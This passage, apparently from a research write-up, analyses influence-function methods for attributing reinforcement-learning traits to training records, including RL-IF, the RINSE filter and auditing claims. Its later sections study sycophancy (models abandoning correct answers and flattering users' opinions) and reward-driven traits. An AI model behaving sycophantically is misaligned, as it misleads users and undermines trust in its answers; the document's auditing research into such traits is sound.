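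Suppose a model has one parameter, and leaving out a record shifts that parameter by 0.10 by the end of the record's round. The next round has two steps, each with an optimization factor of 0.9 and a sampling factor of 0.05. After the first step, the shift is $0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.095$. After the second, it is $0.9 \times 0.095 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.0905$. Without the sampling term, the shift after both steps would be 0.081.

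With more parameters, the optimization term alone can reverse the sign of a record's effect. Suppose leaving out a record shifts two parameters by $(0.10, -0.06)$, and the target's gradient is $(1, 1)$. The target rises by 0.04 without the record, so the record looks harmful. If the next round shrinks the first shift to 0.02 and leaves the second unchanged, the target's change without the record becomes $0.02 - 0.06 = -0.04$, which means the record helped.

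### Scoring every record in one backward pass

Liu and colleagues score every record at once using the same backward procedure as for a single round, with a second vector to carry the sampling effect.

1. Set a vector $U$ to the target's gradient at the final parameters, and a second vector $V$ to zero.
2. At each step, going backward, take the inner product of $U$ with $-\frac{\eta}{b}g_z$ for every record in the minibatch. These are the records' scores.
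3. Add $S^\top U$ to $V$, then multiply $U$ by $I - \eta H$.
4. At the start of the round, add $V$ to $U$, reset $V$ to zero and continue with the previous round.

The order matters because $V$ holds the influence of the policy that collected the round's buffer. That policy depends on records from earlier rounds but not on records in the same round, so $V$ must not enter $U$ until the backward pass leaves the round.

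Computing $S^\top U$ takes only inner products and a weighted sum of gradients, with no Hessian. The method takes more storage than attribution within a single round, because it needs the saved parameters from every round it covers. Liu and colleagues reduced the number of trained parameters in their language-model experiment by using LoRA, which keeps the original network fixed and trains small added matrices.

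### How well the scores predict retraining

The most demanding test covered two consecutive rounds on two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. Liu and colleagues drew 100 random sets of 4,096 records, each about half of the data from the two rounds. For each set, they removed those records, retrained the policy 32 times, and let it collect new rollouts. They compared the average change in the target with the sum of the removed records' scores. The table gives the rank correlations, with standard errors over three seeds.

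| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | $-0.031 \pm 0.058$ | $-0.063 \pm 0.032$ |
| TracIn | $0.055 \pm 0.102$ | $0.138 \pm 0.037$ |
| RL-IF without the sampling term | $0.191 \pm 0.037$ | $0.218 \pm 0.027$ |
| Full RL-IF | $0.192 \pm 0.033$ | $0.218 \pm 0.026$ |

Both versions of RL-IF did better than TracIn, the plain gradient product, but the lead is only about 1.3 standard errors on Ant and 1.7 on HalfCheetah if the errors are independent. All the correlations are low. A correlation of about 0.2 explains roughly 4% of the variation in the ranking, so even the better scores are weak predictors of which sets of records mattered most.

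Random variation between reruns may account for part of this. Correlating the average of 16 reruns with the average of the other 16 would show how much, and therefore the highest correlation any method could reach. The test also assumes that scores are additive, which is doubtful when half the data is removed.

RL-IF did much better on stored buffers, where the sampling effect is absent. Its scores correlated highly with the measured effects of removing single records, and the correlation declined only slowly as the period grew from one round to five. RL-IF therefore seems to estimate the optimization effect reasonably well. The lower correlations with fresh rollouts could come from noise, from removing such large sets, or from sampling effects that the estimator misses.

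### Can the sampling term be dropped?

Dropping the sampling term changed the correlations by at most 0.001. Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimization effect alone is often a good approximation, and support this with a theorem. It compares how the full recursion and the version without sampling carry a shift through $h$ later rounds. If $P_{\text{full}}$ and $P_{\text{opt}}$ are the matrices that do this, then

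$$\|P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{opt}}\| \le \big(e^{\alpha}h^{\alpha} - 1\big)\prod_{t}\|A_t\|, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2}.$$

$A_t$ is the product of the optimization factors in round $t$. The theorem assumes that gradients have norm at most $G$ and Hessians have norm at most $\Lambda$. The constant $L$ limits how sharply the distribution of rollouts can respond to a small change in the policy. With $M$ steps per round, the step size must be $\eta_0/(kM)$ in the $k$-th round after the record's own, and $\eta_0\Lambda$ must be less than 1.

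With $\alpha = 0.1$, the factor in front of the product is about 0.30 after five rounds and 0.75 after a hundred. It grows this slowly because the steps shrink. If the step size stayed constant and each round allowed a relative gap of 10%, the factor would be $1.1^h - 1$, which is 0.61 after five rounds and nearly 14,000 after a hundred. These are upper limits and the real gap may be far smaller, but with constant steps the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful for a long run.

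The experiments don't meet the assumptions either. Liu and colleagues list a single learning rate for each task, not a shrinking schedule. On Ant, they measured a largest Hessian eigenvalue of about 2,400 and used a learning rate of 0.0001 with 20 passes over each buffer. Even with only one step per pass, $\eta_0\Lambda$ would be $20 \times 0.0001 \times 2{,}400 = 4.8$, well above the limit of 1. They also trained on Ant with Adam rather than SGD.

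The two-round test is also a weak test of the sampling effect. Second-round records can't have a sampling effect, because the policy collects no more training data before the measurement, and first-round records can affect only one new buffer. A training run on Ant lasted 500 rounds, so an early record could affect hundreds of buffers.

The full estimator includes only part of the sampling effect. A changed policy takes different actions in a given state and also reaches different states. Liu and colleagues approximate the probability of a record by the probability of its action, which leaves out the change in states.

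The part of the sampling effect that $S$ includes may largely cancel in PPO. Suppose the policy being trained gives an action a probability of 0.3. If the policy that collected the buffer took this action in 20 of 100 visits to a state, each of those records has a probability ratio of $0.3/0.2 = 1.5$, for a total weight of 30. If a shifted policy took it 25 times, each ratio would be 1.2 and the total would still be 30. The formula for $S$ includes the five extra records but not the smaller ratios, because it treats the old probabilities as fixed. Changes in the states the policy reaches and in the advantages computed there don't cancel, but $S$ omits both. The close agreement between the two versions of RL-IF is therefore weak evidence about the size of the true sampling effect.

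Keeping the sampling term did give better results in one experiment, which used FrozenLake and two rounds with fresh rollouts. The correlation with the measured effects of removing single records was 0.69 for full RL-IF, 0.46 without the sampling term and 0.54 for TracIn. The standard errors for the last two were about 0.16, so the difference could be chance. Liu and colleagues connect the difference to the ratio $\eta\sqrt{L}/\Lambda$, which was more than 10,000 times as large on FrozenLake as on Ant. Most of that factor of 10,000 comes from dividing by the curvature $\Lambda$, although in the theorem a larger $\Lambda$ makes the bound looser. Without the division, the FrozenLake value is only about ten times as large as the Ant value.

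Hu and colleagues warned that errors from ignoring the sampling effect may compound exponentially over rounds. Rege gives a way to tell when this would happen. The method lets the data respond to a record for the next $L$ rounds, then keeps the process that generates the data as it was in the original run. The error from stopping at $L$ is the sum of the omitted rounds' contributions. Each contribution depends on how much of the parameter shift remains, how strongly the data respond to it, and how much the outcome depends on which data arrive.

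If the shift shrinks by 10% each round, only about 0.5% of it remains after 50 rounds, so a short window is enough. With 10% growth per round, it would instead reach 117 times its original size. Two rounds of training can't show which case better describes a long run, and Liu and colleagues don't settle when sampling effects become dominant.

### RINSE

Liu and colleagues used the version without the sampling term to build a filter called RINSE. It divides training into windows of up to five rounds and processes each window twice.

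1. Run ordinary PPO for up to five rounds, saving the buffers and parameters. Stop early if the average return falls.
2. Score every record in the window by its effect on the last policy, using fresh rollouts from that policy as the reference data.
3. Drop the records with the most negative effects on the return target, up to a set discard rate.
4. Go back to the policy from the start of the window and train it again on the filtered buffers.

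The retrained policy then starts the next window. Retraining uses no new rollouts, so the data stay fixed within a window and the sampling effect is zero by construction. Omitting the sampling term therefore introduces no error here, but RINSE's results are not evidence that the sampling effect is small in ordinary training.

Reusing the buffers also limits the length of a window. From the second round on, the retrained policy learns from rollouts that a different policy collected, and the mismatch can grow with each round. Liu and colleagues tried windows of one to ten rounds on Ant and HalfCheetah. The benefit levelled off at four or five rounds, and the longest windows sometimes did slightly worse.

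Deng and colleagues found a similar limit in supervised learning, where mismatched rollouts can't be the cause. They selected training examples by their estimated effect a set number of steps later. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but accumulates more approximation error. On handwritten digits, looking 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

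### RINSE against one-round filtering

Liu and colleagues compared RINSE with IIF, Hu and colleagues' one-round filter. The table shows the data and time each filter needed to reach 90%, 95% and 100% of PPO's best return, averaged over the three levels. Both are given as percentages of what ordinary PPO needed.

| Task | IIF, data | RINSE, data | IIF, time | RINSE, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 86% | 75% | 110% | 103% |
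| HalfCheetah | 58% | 45% | 75% | 64% |
| LunarLander | 53% | 50% | 76% | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 75% | 47% | 95% | 68% |
| Hopper | 72% | 64% | 95% | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 64% | 54% | 133% | 116% |

RINSE needed the least data on every task. On average across the six tasks, it used 44% less data than PPO and IIF used 32% less, so IIF's one-round scores gave most of the saving. Both filters took longer than PPO on Ant and FrozenLake, and IIF was faster than RINSE on LunarLander.

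IIF's slow times are probably due more to the code or hardware than to one-round filtering itself. On FrozenLake, IIF used 64% of PPO's data but took 133% of its time, so each round took about twice as long as a PPO round. Scoring added far less time than that in the original experiments.

RINSE's times are also hard to interpret. In a separate breakdown, scoring and retraining added 112% to the time per round on Ant. With 75% of the data, RINSE should then have taken about 59% longer than PPO, not 3%. The figures for data are easier to rely on.

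The conditions differed from those in the original IIF experiments. Liu and colleagues' version of PPO used a penalty in place of clipping, and on FrozenLake they set the penalty to zero, so that task had neither safeguard. Both filters used the same discard rate on each task. This shouldn't have put IIF at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues tuned the rate to maximize IIF's performance.

RINSE's best returns were clearly higher than IIF's only on Ant and BipedalWalker. On Ant, the average best return was 734 for PPO, 862 for IIF and 1,643 for RINSE, though RINSE's standard error was 409. On LunarLander the two filters were almost equal, at 195.0 and 195.3, while PPO reached 99.1.

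The multi-round scores may not explain all of these gains, because RINSE also ends a window when the return falls. With fixed-length windows, training was slow and erratic on Ant and BipedalWalker, the two tasks where RINSE gained most, so the stopping rule contributed much of the benefit there. The cleanest control would drop records at random while keeping the same windows, stopping rule and retraining.

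Liu and colleagues also tested RINSE on reducing toxicity in GPT-Neo 2.7B, with windows of two rounds and a discard rate of 10%. Each round took about 1.5 times as long as in standard training, but RINSE needed far fewer rounds. Overall, it reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. By automatic measures, the RINSE model's text was at least as fluent and varied as the standard model's at equal toxicity, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from degraded writing.

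## Using round-by-round scores to explain a trait built up over a run

Researchers have compared multi-round estimates with retraining over only a few rounds, but a trait such as sycophancy may build up over hundreds. A simpler way to cover a long run is to score each round separately and add up the scores.

### Adding up the rounds

Choose one trait target $f$ and keep it fixed for the whole run. If $\theta^{(k)}$ are the parameters at the start of round $k$ and $D_k$ is that round's buffer, the total change over $K$ rounds is

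$$f(\theta^{(K)}) - f(\theta^{(0)}) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big[f(\theta^{(k+1)}) - f(\theta^{(k)})\big] = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\sum_{z \in D_k} I_k(z) + r_k\Big].$$

The first equality is exact because the intermediate values cancel. In the second, $I_k(z)$ is the influence score of record $z$ in round $k$, and $r_k$ is the part of the round's change that the scores don't account for. We can find $r_k$ by measuring the target before and after the round and subtracting the sum of the scores from the change. If the target rose by 0.60 and the scores add up to 0.51, $r_k$ is 0.09, or 15% of the round's change.

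The scores must cover every step of the round and include the factor $\eta/b$. Without that factor, rounds with different learning rates would count equally. The target must also stay the same from round to round. The return target that Hu and colleagues use for filtering takes its data from the current buffer, so it changes every round, and its scores don't add up to the change in any single quantity. The effects of AdamW's weight decay and of the gradients Adam carries into the next round end up in the remainder unless they are tracked separately.

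Large positive and negative scores can cancel over a run, as they can within a group of records, so it is safer to report the positive and negative totals along with the net change.

Round-by-round scores describe the run as it happened. They can show that a set of responses pushed the trait up by 0.3 in round 12, given that round's parameters and rollouts. But they don't measure how those parameters and rollouts depended on earlier rounds.

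### An invented two-round example

The following invented numbers show how much the missing dependence can matter. A model shows some behaviour in 1% of its responses, and each rewarded instance adds 1 to the behaviour's log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its rate. Each round has 100 rollouts. The second column shows the original run, and the third shows a rerun in which training skips the first instance.

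| | Original run | Without the first instance |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at the start | 1% | 1% |
| Instances used in round 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rate after round 1 | 2.7% | 1% |
| Instances in round 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Rate after round 2 | 36% | 2.7% |
| Total gain in log-odds | 4 | 1 |

Four instances each added 1 to the log-odds, so local accounting gives the first instance a quarter of the gain. But removing it would have eliminated three quarters of the gain, because round 2 would then have had about one instance instead of three. One of the three lost units is the instance's direct contribution, and the other two are its sampling effect. Replaying round 2 on the stored rollouts would measure only the direct contribution.

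The table uses typical counts. If the behaviour occurs at a rate of 1%, 100 rollouts contain no instance of it about 37% of the time, and in those reruns the rate would still be 1% after round 2.

The share also depends on the scale, so an auditor who reports a share should state which scale they used. In percentage points, round 1 contributed 1.7 of the total rise of 34.5. This gives the first instance a share of only 5%, even though removing it eliminates 95% of the rise.

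### When early instances compound

In this example, the sampling effect is twice as large as the direct effect. But when Liu and colleagues ran two-round tests on simulated robots, dropping the sampling term made almost no difference. A slightly more general version of the example shows how both results are possible.

Let each round have $N$ rollouts and let each instance add $\eta$ to the log-odds, so a round adds $\eta N p$ on average. If the log-odds start a round higher by a small amount $\delta$, the rate is higher by about $p(1-p)\delta$, and the round adds an extra $\eta N p(1-p)\delta$. The difference grows from $\delta$ to

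$$\delta\,\big[1 + \eta N p (1-p)\big].$$

When the steps are small, the rate $p$ grows by the same factor in that round, so an early difference in log-odds grows in proportion to the rate. If the rate rises from 1% to 20% over a run, an early difference of 0.01 becomes about 0.2, however many rounds the rise takes. If the rate rises from 1% to 1.02% in two rounds, the difference grows by only 2%.

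A two-round test can find a negligible sampling effect even if the effect would be large over hundreds of rounds. The effect should stay small when the behaviour is already common, when its rate barely changes, or when most rollouts carry information about it. On Ant and HalfCheetah, every step has an advantage, so learning doesn't depend on a rare event. Compounding is most likely when a behaviour starts out rare, earns reward only when it occurs, and becomes much more common.

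The model assumes that only sampled instances raise the rate. If other rollouts indirectly reinforce the same behaviour, losing one instance matters less. The update rule also affects whether early differences grow. They don't in Rege's bandit, because the learner takes smaller steps for more likely arms, but PPO and GRPO make no such correction.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derived a similar result for GRPO. Take two kinds of correct solution, $y_1$ and $y_2$, with the same reward. The expected change in the logarithm of their probability ratio in one update is

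$$\eta\, A^{+} K\, \big(\pi(y_1) - \pi(y_2)\big),$$

where $A^{+}$ is the advantage of a correct response and $K$ is the number of responses in the group. With eight responses and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, this is $0.8\,\eta A^{+}$. Once the probabilities have moved to 0.5 and 0.1, it is $3.2\,\eta A^{+}$, so the more common solution pulls away faster and faster. In a small simulated task where all the correct answers started out equally likely, GRPO amplified whichever one chance had favoured until it dominated.

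This is relevant to any trait that the reward neither requires nor penalizes, such as a habit of phrasing. Chance in the early rounds could decide which habit takes over, and local scores from later rounds would credit the many rollouts that already had it. But the simulated policy had a separate adjustable number for each answer, so what it learned about one answer did not carry over to the others. Language models share parameters between responses, which could weaken the effect or spread it.

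Updates can't build up a trait until it appears in at least one rollout. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) trained a model with GRPO to enter a three-colour passcode. For one passcode, the model already succeeded 60% of the time, and eight updates raised this to 100%. For another, groups of 256 responses contained no success, and the success rate stayed at zero.

### How the reinforcing records change

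Scores from successive rounds can also show which data reinforce a behaviour at different stages of training. Hu and colleagues studied the simulated car that learns to slow down behind another vehicle. In each round, they examined the records that most raised the probability of slowing down in one such situation, and found three phases.

In the top records from early in training, either the car slowed down and the advantage was positive, or it did something else and the advantage was negative. The traffic situation hardly mattered. In the second phase the same pattern held, but the top records came mainly from situations like the target one, in which the car was close behind another vehicle. In the last phase, as learning converged, most scores were near zero and noise determined much of the ranking.

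To measure the change, Hu and colleagues computed the roughness of the scores in each round:

$$\text{roughness} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{\text{pairs }(i,j)} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2.$$

Here $v_i$ is a record's score divided by the largest score in the round. The weight $w_{ij}$ is close to 1 for similar records and close to 0 for very different ones, and $W$ is the sum of the weights over all pairs. Similarity was judged by the internal representations of the fully trained network, and only records with positive scores were included. Roughness is low when similar records have similar scores.

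For example, suppose records A and B are similar, with a weight of 0.9, and record C differs from both, with a weight of 0.1 for each pair. If A, B and C score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the roughness is 0.14. If B and C swap scores, the roughness rises to 0.72.

Roughness was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second and stayed low in the third, with small fluctuations. The same sequence appeared in Acrobot, the arm-swinging task. The drop supports the move from a general pattern to similar situations, but the low value in the third phase is harder to interpret. If the scores were mostly noise, similar records should have had unrelated scores, and roughness should have risen again. It may have stayed low because the scores were divided by the largest one, so a single outlier would shrink the other values and the differences between them. Shuffling the scores among the records and recomputing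 roughness would show how much of the low value reflects real clustering.

### From one action to a trait

A trait has to show across many situations, so slowing down in one traffic situation is not yet a trait. Hu and colleagues also chose a behaviour whose probability rose throughout training. The second phase suggests that different situations may have different top records. To explain cautious driving in general, one would need to score the records against many kinds of situation and check whether the same ones matter in most of them.

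OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a trait that did spread this way. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so a response in that style was about 78 times as likely to contain one as any other response. OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs with and without the creature words on the same tasks, and found that the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

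Training applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. A trait target should therefore include prompts where the reward did not apply. Some of the model's rollouts also became supervised training data for later models, and the supervised data for GPT-5.5 contained many creature words. Scores from a single reinforcement learning run would not capture influence that passes through supervised data.

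OpenAI attributed the trait to a reward, whereas local scores would have produced a long list of rollouts that mention goblins. Splitting each rollout's advantage by source of reward and adding up the scores for each source could bring us closer to a useful explanation. OpenAI's evidence is strong on what the reward favoured but weaker on what would have happened without it. The company removed the reward and filtered the data, but it doesn't report comparing two models that differ only in that reward.

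### Causes before reinforcement learning

The scores summed over rounds explain only how the trait changed during reinforcement learning. If the model already had some of the trait before then, the scores don't explain that part.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training for three open models. Two of them, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, went through supervised training, then DPO on preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks of the answers. Three tests measured the percentage of cases in which a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, sided with the user's stated opinions, or protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

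| Model and test | Base model | After supervised training | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, gives up correct answers | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| OLMo 3, sides with opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| OLMo 3, protects self-image | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3, gives up correct answers | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Tülu 3, sides with opinions | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
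| Tülu 3, protects self-image | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Reinforcement learning changed five of the six scores by about 4 points or less. The sixth, OLMo 3's tendency to side with the user's opinions, rose by 11.7 points, from 81.8% to 93.5%. Even a perfect account of every round would explain only that rise, not the 81.8% that was there before reinforcement learning. These rewards were mostly for correct answers, so the table doesn't show the effect of rewarding human approval, which encourages flattery more directly.

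The measure also affects which stage looks responsible. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 on factual questions, challenging its correct answers with short objections such as "Are you sure?" The share of answers the model changed to wrong ones rose from 12% after supervised training to 32% after DPO, then stayed stable during reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues found a rise of only 3.3 points at the DPO stage on a similar test with different questions and longer, escalating objections. In both papers, though, most of this behaviour was in place before reinforcement learning began.

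Earlier training can also determine what a model can learn through reinforcement learning. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models for producing an exact film quote. Models that had first practised the quote in supervised training learned it quickly, while models trained to avoid it never did. An unmodified model that already produced the quote about 3.5% of the time learned it after a 40-step plateau, but another that produced it about 0.5% of the time did not learn it.

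Those two unmodified models also differed in size and family, so the figures don't establish a threshold. A rate of 0.5% is one success per 200 responses, and a run that samples more responses might succeed. Clay and colleagues also report that rewarding partial progress can teach behaviours the starting model almost never produces. The supervised training gives the clearest evidence because it changed the starting rate directly. After such training, local scores would credit the successful rollouts, although the model could produce them only because of the earlier training. The nonsense word in Nautiyal's experiment is a similar case, because his setup required ten supervised examples before GRPO could reinforce the word.

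### Causes spread thinly over the data

Blank and colleagues also looked for the training examples behind the rise from 12% to 32%. The DPO dataset had 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and none showed a model giving in to a user who wrongly objected. Only 11 pairs involved a factual correction by the user.

The method used to rank the pairs compares each pair's effect on the model's internal activity with the change DPO produced. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Here, removing as many as 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. But 75,000 pairs drawn at random from the part of the data with the strongest effect were enough to produce the full increase in sycophancy.

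The source was the choice of models that wrote the responses. In that part of the data, a large model wrote all the preferred responses and a small one wrote all the rejected ones, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Swapping the labels, so that training favoured the small model's responses, lowered the trained model's sycophancy rate to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of models, the log ratio of their sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

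In a case like this, adding up scores and removing data give very different answers. Dividing the rise of 20 percentage points evenly gives less than 0.0001 points per pair. At that rate, the 60,000 removed pairs would account for 4.6 points, but removing them changed little because training on the remaining pairs had the same effect. A complete account could therefore be correct without identifying any data worth removing.

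DPO uses a fixed dataset, and GRPO has no pair of models writing good and bad responses, so this mechanism doesn't carry over directly. But a reward that slightly favours agreement on thousands of prompts could produce a similarly weak signal, which may still be detectable in group totals. Suppose each response contributes 0.05 units on average and each score has a random error of 1 unit. The error hides the contribution in any single score, but the total for 10,000 responses is 500, with an error of about 100 if the errors are independent. Totals by prompt type or source of reward are therefore more informative than a list of top rollouts.

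### Scores that fade once the trait is common

A trait can also become too common to attribute. Suppose a GRPO reward depends only on whether a response shows the trait, and the trait has rate $p$. *Thinking Seeds* (2026) gives the probability that all $G$ responses in a group earn the same reward, which leaves the group without a reward gradient:

$$p^{G} + (1-p)^{G}.$$

With groups of eight, this is under 1% when the rate is 50%, but 66% at a rate of 95% and 92% at 99%.

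Among the groups with a gradient, the highest scores move to a different kind of response. The scores below are for the earlier policy with two actions and one parameter, where action 1 is the trait and its log-probability is the target. They assume a large group and leave out the learning rate.

| Rate of the trait | Score of a response with it | Score of a response without it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
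| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0006 | 0.21 | 0.011 |

When 95% of responses have the trait, the average score is less than a twentieth of its earlier value. The highest scores now belong to the rare responses without the trait, which have large negative advantages. Training against these responses maintains the trait, but an auditor could easily mistake them for its origin.

Using the log-odds as the target slows the fading, because its gradient doesn't shrink as the rate approaches 100%. In the same example, the average score falls only from 0.50 to 0.22. But the log-odds target can't help with groups in which every response earns the same reward. The best protection is to save the parameters, optimizer state and buffers from early rounds, measure the trait regularly, and analyze the rounds in which it rose fastest.

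### What an auditor can claim

Suppose an auditor has scored every round of a run against a fixed trait target and has confirmed by replaying some rounds that the scores are accurate. The auditor can then make statements about the run as it happened:

- "In round 12, these 40 responses together raised the trait target by about 0.3."
- "Responses to medical questions account for 60% of the net rise in the target, and 8% of the rise has no explanation."
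- "Early in the run, most of the push came from rewarded responses with the trait. Later it came from penalized responses without it."

Each statement is about the target. To draw a conclusion about the trait, the auditor has to sample new responses to prompts that weren't used to build the target and check that the trait itself became more common. Stronger claims require further experiments.

| Claim that local scores don't support | Extra evidence it needs |
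|---|---|
| "Without this response, the model would not have developed the trait." | Reruns from the start of that round, with and without the response, that collect new rollouts until the end of training |
| "The trait began in these rounds." | Measurements of the trait after each earlier stage of training |
| "Removing the top-scoring responses would prevent the trait." | Full runs with that filter, compared with runs that remove the same number of responses at random |
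| "This reward caused the trait." | Runs that differ only in the reward |
| "No response has a high score, so reinforcement learning didn't cause the trait." | The change in the trait during reinforcement learning, and score totals for large groups of responses |

Every experiment that involves new rollouts needs several random seeds. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two rewards and found that results varied more between runs with the same reward than between the two rewards. For one reward, the measured effect was $+0.046$, $-0.070$ and $+0.110$ in three runs, so a single run could have shown either a positive or a negative effect.

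Nautiyal's three runs suggest roughly how many repetitions a trait might need. The runs had identical settings, but the final rate of the planted word had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If other runs vary as much, an auditor would need about 32 runs with a response and 32 without it to measure a difference of 15 points with a standard error of 7.5. That is practical for a small model, but for a large one the auditor would probably have to test whole groups of rollouts or a change in the reward, where the effect should be larger.
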